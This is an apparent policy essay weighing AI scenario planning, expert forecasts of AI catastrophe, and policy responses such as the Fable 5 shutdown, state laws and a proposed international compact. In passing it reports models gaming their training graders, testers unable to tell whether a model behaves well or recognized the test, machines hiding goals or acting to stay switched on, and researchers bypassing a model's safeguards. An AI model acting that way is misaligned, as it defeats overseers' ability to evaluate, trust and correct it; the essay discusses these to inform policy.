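A policy that works in three scenarios out of five doesn't have a 60% chance of working, because nobody chose the scenarios to be equally likely. Someone who expects Take-Off should give that scenario more weight than the other four combined. In practice, planners can hardly avoid judging what is likely. When Britain's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed that AI would be very capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, according to the Government Office for Science. That may well have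 been sensible, but it left the department's plans untested against a future in which progress slows.

Vague advice can also pass every test. In 2023 the officials recommended reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely and cooperating more with other countries, because these would help in all five scenarios. These recommendations are so general that it is hard to imagine a scenario in which they wouldn't help. Testing is more useful for a specific plan, such as spending £3 billion on particular courses, because such a plan can fail.

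Stress-testing works better for policies that prepare for a future, like the courses, than for policies that try to prevent one, because the planner keeps each scenario fixed and changes only the policy. An agreement to stop an arms race would look like a failure in Take-Off, where the arms race is part of the story, even though the agreement would be meant to make Take-Off less likely.

For policies like this, the British officials recommend backcasting, which means choosing a future and working backwards from it. If the aim is for countries to follow shared safety standards by 2030, inspectors must be able to check compliance before then. Before that, governments have to agree on which systems the standards cover, and someone has to fund research into how to check them. The officials then separate the steps their own government can take from those it can only persuade others to take. Britain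 could fund the research alone, but it couldn't make the United States or China admit the inspectors.

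## Do scenarios and forecasts show that several futures are realistic?

Scenarios alone can't prove that humanity has several realistic futures, because they don't show whether any of those futures is likely. In 2023 the British officials let experts vote for the five most diverse and interesting futures on a shortlist, so the set was bound to be varied. A ministry can still test its plans against five scenarios without knowing whether any of them is likely.

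Suppose a bag holds 96 red balls and one each of blue, green, yellow and white. To show visitors the variety, someone lines up one ball of each color on a table. All five balls came from the bag, but the display doesn't show that a blind draw is 96 times as likely to produce red as blue.

The UK's Government Office for Science didn't estimate how likely its scenarios were. It also left out any new action by the British government, so the scenarios can't show that its policies decide which future arrives. The office itself called such inaction before 2030 implausible. In its 2026 set, the office adds that the real future will include elements of every scenario. That is sensible advice for planners, but it means that hardly any event could prove the set wrong.

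### How stories change people's estimates

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Yet *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports a typical estimate of 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension.

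The analysts found the suspension easier to imagine because the invasion explained it. *AI 2027* has many such details, including a stolen model and a committee vote. They help readers understand how a disaster could happen, but each one makes the exact story less likely.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes a related problem with scenario exercises. After specialists worked through detailed scenarios for several possible futures of Canada and Japan, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The effect was stronger among open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, probably because they could more easily imagine how each future could come about.

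Suppose a minister gives a 50% chance that AI remains a useful tool, 30% that it causes mass unemployment and 20% that people lose control of it. After reading a vivid story about each outcome, the minister raises the estimates to 60%, 50% and 40%. These add up to 150%, so an adviser divides each by 1.5 and gets 40%, 33% and 27%. The three probabilities are now much closer together, although the minister has learned nothing new about AI. Scenario exercises can therefore make people believe that several futures are realistic whether or not they are.

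The same effect can help people who are too sure of themselves. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), the management scholar Paul Schoemaker reports experiments in which business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found no overall change in confidence when experts used scenarios to judge long-term transport investments. But the experts came to favor more flexible investments and those that did well in the scenario they had just used. So scenarios may help someone who is 95% sure of a robot takeover but mislead someone already considering several outcomes.

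In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasts. Planners would first write the scenarios, then look for questions that will be settled soon and whose likely answers differ between scenarios. For example, they could ask whether most large companies will still require a person to approve an AI agent's work at the end of 2028. Suppose most would have dropped this requirement by then in 80% of futures like Transformation Economy, but in only 20% of futures like Augmented Growth. A planner who had considered the two scenarios equally likely, and then saw most companies drop the requirement, should favor Transformation Economy by four to one. The planner could also check later how accurate the forecasters were, which is impossible for a scenario with no probability attached.

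### What became of the 2023 scenarios

The British officials gave each of their 2023 scenarios some turning points for 2025, so it is possible to compare them with events.

| Scenario | A turning point for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Investors pull out of AI, which causes a brief financial crisis | The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 |
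| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centers pushes developers toward narrow systems | Developers built general agents that carry out long tasks |
| AI “Wild West” | Authoritarian states' companies sell cheap, capable AI around the world | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January 2025, and China came to lead in models that anyone can download |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | A conflict cuts the supply of chips, so open developers learn to manage with fewer | The world's stock of AI chips kept growing, though DeepSeek did manage with less money |
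| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A breakthrough ends doubts about further progress | Developers taught models to reason before answering, and progress continued |

No scenario got everything right, but AI Disappoints was the least accurate about what AI can do. It described systems that, even in 2030, struggle with complex multi-step reasoning and usually need close supervision. According to figures from the testing group METR, quoted by the Government Office for Science, the best models in March 2024 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person four minutes. By February 2026, they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours.

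The story was more accurate about how businesses use AI. Only about one British firm in four used AI in 2026, and in those firms less than a third of employees did. Legal worries and old computer systems can limit a company's use of AI even when the models are good.

Some of the most worrying developments in Knife's Edge happened earlier than in the scenario. It describes testers near 2030 who can't tell whether an AI is behaving well or has recognized the test. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute already had this problem with Anthropic's models in 2026.

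In their 2026 edition, the officials replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn, in which AI still becomes much better than it was in mid-2026. They kept the market crash but moved it from 2025 to 2028. They also turned the Wild West scenario into Open Frontier and lowered its capability score from 3 to 1, because it now represents a slowdown. These changes reflect what the officials thought they had to correct and aren't an independent test. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because the new ones start from the best AI of 2026.

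### The plateau that didn't come in 2026

A more recent scenario has also quickly become outdated. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the Centre for Future Generations' plateau scenario year by year, beginning in mid-2025. Until early 2026, its models still make basic physics errors, such as the claim that bowling balls float, which is true only of those under about 12 pounds. General agents lose track of long tasks. By late 2026, progress has largely stopped because developers have run out of good data and investors have lost patience.

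In November 2026, METR reported that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models could complete tasks up to 27 hours long on a new, harder set. The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day.

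Özcan and colleagues were right about several smaller things. They expected coding agents to become routine in software teams by mid-2026, and they expected models to trick the programs that grade them in training, as Google's still did in 2026. A general plateau could still come, but it would start from a much higher level. METR's tests mostly use software tasks with clear answers, and the British officials warn that these tests don't directly measure messier office work. AI could therefore stall at that work while still improving at mathematics and programming.

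An older story failed in a different way. In May 2023, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute held a workshop on AI policy, where one group described how the world might come to pause AI development. In their story, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, which was almost exactly right, since the company released it that August. Terrorists then use a similar model in 2026 to blackmail politicians around the world, and the scandal leads to a treaty. But the story puts China at least five years behind, still without a model as good as GPT-4 when the pause begins. By 2026, Chinese companies actually led the development of downloadable models, which were only about three months behind the best closed ones.

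This error matters because, in the story, China signs the treaty to get access to chips that its industry badly needs. If its AI industry were much stronger, China would have less reason to accept such a deal. That makes this route to a pause less plausible, though governments could still agree to one for other reasons.

Events so far have counted most against futures in which AI stalls before it becomes a useful agent, developers retreat to narrow tools, or America keeps a lead of many years. They give much less evidence about who will own advanced robots or whether people will keep control of them.

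### Forecasters were too slow as well

Forecasts are easier to check than stories, and several recent ones underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved about a year later. The early proof is consistent with that forecast, but a 60% chance over the whole period implies a lower chance in the first year.

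In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Biologists made a larger error in one of the institute's studies. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 had done so by April 2025.

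These mistakes all concern the speed of progress, and they are a reason to take fast scenarios seriously. They don't show that the same experts underestimate the danger, because someone who misjudges how soon a machine will pass a test may still be right that people will keep it under control.

### What experts say about catastrophe

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers for two speeds of AI progress. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks, so this case includes advanced robots.

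| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, so AI accounts for most of the danger. The same group thought much smaller disasters were likely, with a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put that chance at 70%, and the public put it at 35%.

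Older surveys found similar levels of worry. In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked some for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the average about 16%, so a minority was much more worried than the rest. Others gave a median of 10% when asked about extinction or disempowerment that happens *because people can't control AI*. That is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the researchers seem to have made the same mistake as the analysts in Istanbul.

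Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the common criticism that the effective altruism movement's focus on extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. That may be a fair complaint about priorities, but it doesn't show that 5% is too high. A better objection is that worried researchers may be more willing to answer surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* partly answers this, since nearly all respondents were asked about extinction and did not choose the topic, but worried people may still have been more likely to take part.

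Researchers can also give extinction a 5% chance without thinking about it much. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on thousands of written answers from AI researchers about the technology. It concludes that extinction is not what worries them and that most of their concerns are more immediate and social. But people asked what worries them may write about the harm they expect next year, even if they think a worse one is possible later.

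Experts and superforecasters debated each other in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, but their estimates still differed widely afterward. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, AI experts gave 3% and superforecasters 0.38%.

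Estimates depend even more on who is asked. In March 2026, researchers surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people answered both before and after the talk, and afterwards their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded was 70%. People who come to hear about such a book are hardly a typical sample, and they had just heard its argument.

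Company leaders give personal estimates too. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really really badly" at 25%, according to Understanding AI. His estimate can't be compared with the panel's 10%, because that phrase could include a dictatorship that uses AI and kills far fewer people.

### How much are these numbers worth?

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates at all. There are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory for calculating the risk, whereas insurers can count past car crashes and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. A forecaster's good record on elections doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 separate disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1%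 chance. Even if the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, so a hundred questions may not be enough to tell which forecaster is better.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The tournament's researchers found that the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when they presented the question differently. Ezra Karger, the tournament's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody yet knows a good way to get forecasts of very unlikely events.

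*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends giving numerical probabilities because they let people say precisely what they expect and put forecasters' reputations at stake. It also argues that the exact figures matter less to a government than the early signs of catastrophe that forecasters identify. This seems right about the early signs, but it is a modest defense of the numbers. If the exact figures don't matter much, a minister shouldn't choose between two policies because one expert says 5% and another says 10%.

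The surveys are good evidence that most people who study AI don't think disaster is inevitable, since a median estimate of 5% or 10% is far from almost certain. But these experts could be wrong.

### Disagreement doesn't make the future open

In the 1950s, geologists disagreed about whether continents move. The answer was already fixed, so averaging their opinions would not have given the actual chance that Africa would drift. Experts' disagreement about robots could likewise come from not knowing something that is already fixed, such as how hard it is to give machines the right goals.

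An average forecast of 50% that machines will take over can make the future look wide open even when none of the experts surveyed thinks that people's decisions will make a difference. For example, one expert could be certain that machines will take over no matter what people do, and another could be just as certain that they won't.

In spring 2026, the panel's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity. They gave 24% to a change on the scale of agriculture and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans, which leaves 30% for less important outcomes. These averages don't show whether individual experts consider all four outcomes realistic, because they would be the same if 35% of the experts were certain of the first, 24% of the second, and so on. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* finds that about half the variation in forecasts comes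 from disagreement between experts and the other half from individual experts being unsure.

Sometimes the disagreement persists after long discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them for the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group said 20% and the skeptical group 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change someone's mind. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The two groups may therefore see the same events by 2030 and still disagree almost as much.

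An expert's uncertainty about an outcome doesn't show that people can affect it. A doctor may give a patient a 50% chance of having a disease, but no treatment changes whether the patient already has it. To show that a robot takeover depends on a government policy, an expert would have to give clearly different probabilities of a takeover with and without the policy.

### Forecasts that include a policy

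The 2026 panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. Its experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely, and many explained that society would have less time to adapt. They also saw a roughly 25% chance that, if progress was rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. When they did not assume rapid progress, they expected hardly any change.

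But AI might advance slowly because of a policy, such as an agreement between governments to slow it down, or because a war destroyed the chip factories, and these would carry very different risks. The panel's figures also can't be combined into an overall risk, because nobody asked the experts how likely rapid progress was. An early version of the institute's report seemed to put that likelihood at 23%. As readers point out in *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for 2030. The institute corrected the wording.

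In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This suggests that such restrictions are feasible, but not that they would make anyone safer. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count as a restriction of the kind forecast, because the models were already public.

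*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a 2023 workshop that asked how policies would affect AI risk. The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how quickly AI took off and how far companies and countries cooperated. They asked experts what would make each scenario more likely, and turned the answers into forecasting questions. For example, participants gave a 51% chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030 if governments controlled AI hardware, compared with 68% if they didn't. Participants were most hopeful about export controls on AI models and limits on access that would stop people using a model to improve itself.

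This is close to what Scoblic and Tetlock had recommended. But only about 20 people took part, and five or six answered each question on average, so one unusual participant could change a result a lot. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative.

The best study so far is about biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert began at 0.3%. The experts then imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and raised the figure to 1.25%. Finally, they imagined two safeguards:

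- AI companies keep their best models closed and make it hard to trick them into giving dangerous help.
- Large economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

With both safeguards in place, the estimated annual risk fell to 0.4%. If the annual risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the safeguards and 4% with them.

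This forecast is direct evidence that experts think the risk of at least one AI disaster depends on policy. The machine is equally capable in both cases, and only people's precautions change. However, the forecasters misjudged how soon AI would match virologists. A terrorist using a chatbot is also a different problem from a machine that acts to stay switched on, since customer checks at DNA companies would do little to stop a machine with other ways to gain power.

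Any forecast that depends on a policy also has to avoid a trap. Suppose advanced robots turn out to be easy to control in half of all possible worlds, with a 2% risk of disaster, and hard to control in the other half, with a 20% risk. A treaty has no effect on the risk in either. But in the hard worlds there are more frightening accidents, so governments sign the treaty in half of them and in only 10% of the easy ones. The risk in worlds with a treaty is then

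(0.05 × 2% + 0.25 × 20%) / 0.30 = 17%,

while in worlds without one it is about 8%. The treaty seems to double the danger although it does nothing.

The trap can also make a useless treaty look effective, if governments sign it mainly in futures where machines are easy to control. Forecasters can avoid this by imagining that a coin toss decided whether governments signed. They would then have to think about the treaty's own effects, such as how many hidden projects its inspectors would find.

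## Which decisions could still change the outcome?

A future with advanced robots might be affected by a treaty, but also by what engineers choose to build, what governments allow, and what voters and researchers tolerate.

### Seatbelts before cars

People could change the order in which technologies arrive even if they can't stop any of them. Supporters of *differential technological development* want to speed up technologies that make the world safer, so that these are ready before the dangerous ones. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which doesn't depend on the combustion engine. Somebody could have invented it before the car, and then drivers wouldn't have had to wait decades for it.

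Dafoe also sees two difficulties. First, someone has to find two viable paths at a moment when a little extra effort would decide between them. Working out even one viable next step is so hard that anyone who can do it could build a good business on it. Second, they have to foresee where each path leads, including the later technologies each makes possible. The seatbelt looks easy to foresee because we already know what cars did. An inventor in 1870 would have had to guess that ordinary people would soon drive fast enough to die in collisions.

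Companies might also do the protective work anyway, because an AI assistant that ignores instructions is a bad product. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the training method that made chatbots useful, in which models learn from people's ratings of their answers. Dafoe suggests that without them, companies might have developed it about two years later. Suppose safety researchers solve a problem in 2029 that companies would have solved in 2031. Solving it early protects people if a machine with that problem would have arrived in 2030, but makes no difference if it would have arrived in 2035. Dafoe therefore favors working on problems that companies can ignore for now, such as how to tell when a machine is hiding its goals.

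Anthropic tried putting protection first in June 2026 by releasing one model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that would use it to defend computer systems. Nobody has measured how many attacks this prevented, and the defenders' head start may be short. In July, US government testers judged a downloadable Chinese model about as good as an American one released six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

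### Assistants and brakes

Luke Drago expects plenty of demand for AI that assists people, because workers whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them competitive. Governments could help by buying such tools early, much as the Apollo program gave the makers of integrated circuits a reliable customer. Drago thinks this has to happen soon, while ordinary people still have money to spend.

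The Japanese nursing homes where staff numbers rose along with robots are some of the best evidence that such machines can keep people in work. But the same program can often assist a person or replace one. A clerk may use an AI agent to draft letters in 2026, and in 2028 the office may let the agent send them and stop employing the clerk. The clerk's job depended on the requirement that a person approve each letter, not on the agent's design.

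Engineers can build in such requirements, and stock exchanges have done something similar. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within minutes, then mostly recovered. Exchanges now stop trading when prices move too suddenly, and have rules for canceling trades that nobody intended. These rules work partly because they apply to everyone on the exchange, so no trader gains an advantage by ignoring them.

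Paul Scharre, who studies AI in war, worries about a "flash escalation" in which automated weapons on both sides respond to each other faster than any person can step in. A stock exchange can halt automated trading, but two armies have no shared authority that can pause their weapons. Each army may also fear that it will lose the battle if it waits for human approval.

AI companies face a similar choice about automating their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls it "not inevitable" that a system will design its own successor without human help, but describes how the company is delegating more and more of this work to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to limit how fast this happens. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of ability,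 its makers would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further.

### What would people do with the time?

Some measures affect only the date a machine arrives, while others affect what kind of machine it is or who controls it. A delay can still decide the outcome if people use the time well. Suppose dangerous machines will arrive in four years, and researchers need six years to learn how to control them. A delay of at least two years would give them enough time, unless it also slowed their research by leaving them without advanced models to study.

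Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, comparing it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In a November post quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but it is much less than the year or two he thinks could help.

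The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that the rules Amodei wants would protect Anthropic from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that regulation can change how AI develops, but doubts that the leading company should set the pace for everyone. A rule that benefits Anthropic can still be a good idea, but the benefit to Anthropic is a reason to let someone else write it.

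### Nineteen days without Fable

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could act. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using them. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

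Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same weaknesses. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised the government early access to future models and quick warnings about misuse, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

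So a government can withdraw some of the world's most capable AI models in an evening, even when many businesses want to use them. But the order restricted access to the models and didn't forbid Anthropic to train the next one. It also worked only because the models ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them.

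The government has been building a more regular system for reviewing new models, mostly in private. A June executive order told agencies to write a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing but creates the kind of test of models' abilities that licensing would need. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", as quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

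In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) thinks early review is reasonable but objects to keeping the framework secret. Companies can't tell which models it covers, and outsiders can't check whether officials are judging danger or rewarding their friends. A later president could also drop it, because Congress hasn't made it law.

### Rules for companies and cars

Some states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier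 AI* (2026).

These laws could make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous result, but they mostly leave it free to keep building. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent. It is too early to tell whether the laws change what companies build.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had an easier job, because a car's behavior is easy to see. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show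 that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Waymo also paused freeway rides in all its other American markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. One state's decision therefore affected passengers in several others. The ban also requires Waymo to improve its cars, rather than just delaying their use. But cars are unusually easy to regulate, since they need permission to use public roads and can't serve Californians from another country. The ban may also lead some passengers to switch to more dangerous human drivers, since Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes Waymo's cars as relatively safe.

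### Agreements between countries

Britain wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed it on November 30, 2026, with four aims set out in Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
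- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The UK AI Security Institute plans to publish draft technical standards, which would give governments something specific to negotiate over. But several of the leading developers are American, and the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

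Burnham hopes that leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, will agree on the compact in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027. METR's latest figures had the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued for the twelve months until the summit, the tasks would become

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 times as long.

Burnham admits the world can't wait that long to act, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times.

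Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to go much further and halt the development of superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers, they take hope from how countries dealt with the Cold War and the hole in the ozone layer. In their book, they propose that an international authority monitor the world's powerful AI chips. They suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without such monitoring.

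Inspectors would have to find the chips and check what they were used for, because the same chips can run an old model or train a new one. Finding them is easier, because only a few factories can make the best chips and a large data center uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide.

Better training methods would be harder to control. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips to train a dangerous system today, and researchers cut that number to a third every year. After *n* years, it takes

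100,000 / 3ⁿ

chips, which is 15 after eight years and 5 after nine. These numbers are invented, but they show how a strict limit on chips could fail within a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, which inspectors would find much harder to detect than a building full of machines.

Nuclear inspections and the June shutdown make a halt look less impossible. The greatest doubt is whether the United States and China would agree to one, since each would have to trust that the other wasn't training a system in secret. Amodei's milder plan has the same problem. His proposal to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees might help, but people running a secret project wouldn't let them in.

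| Measure | What it delays | What it redirects |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access to Fable 5, by 19 days | Safeguards, and testing before release |
| State laws | Nothing directly | What developers tell the public and regulators |
| California's freeway ban | Driverless rides on freeways | How the cars respond to road crews and police |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing directly | Who can check developers and step in |
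| International halt | Superintelligence, while countries comply | Nothing by itself |

### Does the work just move?

Towns can refuse the data centers that AI needs. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 U.S. states decided 41 local measures about data centers and sided against the data centers in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, not about losing control of machines.

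If ten towns each block a data center and companies build nine of them elsewhere, the world has only one fewer data center. The votes are a month old, so it is too early to know how many projects will move. Even when a project moves, the refusal delays it, because finding a new site takes time. But if it moves abroad, American inspectors may no longer be able to monitor it, which could make a later agreement harder to verify.

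The June shutdown is a better test of whether customers have alternatives. Chinese companies released two strong models within about a month of the order, and one of them, Kimi K3, was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard. This shows that a country acting alone can deprive its own companies of customers while the technology stays available elsewhere. It doesn't show that the shutdown sped up Chinese development, since the companies had probably started training both models earlier.

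Researchers can also refuse to take part. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left that company by early October. A company that replaces a researcher with someone 95% as productive loses only 5% of one person's work, but Drago thinks the best people are much harder to replace. He mentions a researcher who refused a billion dollars from Meta, though the researcher later accepted a reportedly higher offer.

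Coxon's resignation probably had more effect through publicity than through the loss of Coxon's work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk that month. But the people most worried about safety are the most likely to resign, and their replacements may be less careful. Dafoe instead joined DeepMind, hoping to influence its leaders from inside.

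People can also put pressure on a company by turning down a job there. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He reports that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates may name a practice just to please Anthropic. Amodei's account is hardly independent evidence, but it describes how refusing a job could change a company's work without stopping it.

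### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Dafoe gives the example of American cities that spread out because people had cars, and where it is now hard to create dense, walkable centers. He thinks scholars often exaggerate this kind of path dependence, since the technology people adopted was frequently the better one anyway. Still, he advises asking before any large investment whether it will make a different choice harder later.

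People don't have to predict everything correctly if they can keep later changes cheap. Suppose a government is choosing between two kinds of hospital robot and has a 60% chance of picking the safer one. If it picks the wrong one, it finds out ten years later, when replacing the robots costs $60 billion. The expected cost of correcting a mistake is

0.4 × $60 billion = $24 billion.

For an extra $5 billion at the start, the government could buy robots with interchangeable parts and keep enough trained staff to manage without them. If that cut the later cost to $20 billion, the expected total would be

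$5 billion + 0.4 × $20 billion = $13 billion.

This is close to Collingridge's own advice to prefer decisions that people can easily correct. Waymo's freeway service was easy to correct. It began in California in November 2025, and when the state stopped it a year later, passengers could still ride on city streets. Releasing a downloadable model is much harder to correct because nobody can recall every copy.

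The dilemma could be worse with a superintelligence if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, people get only one try at getting it right. Waiting for clear evidence is reasonable with robot taxis, but in that case it would be a bad plan with a superintelligence.

### Can a prediction bring itself about?

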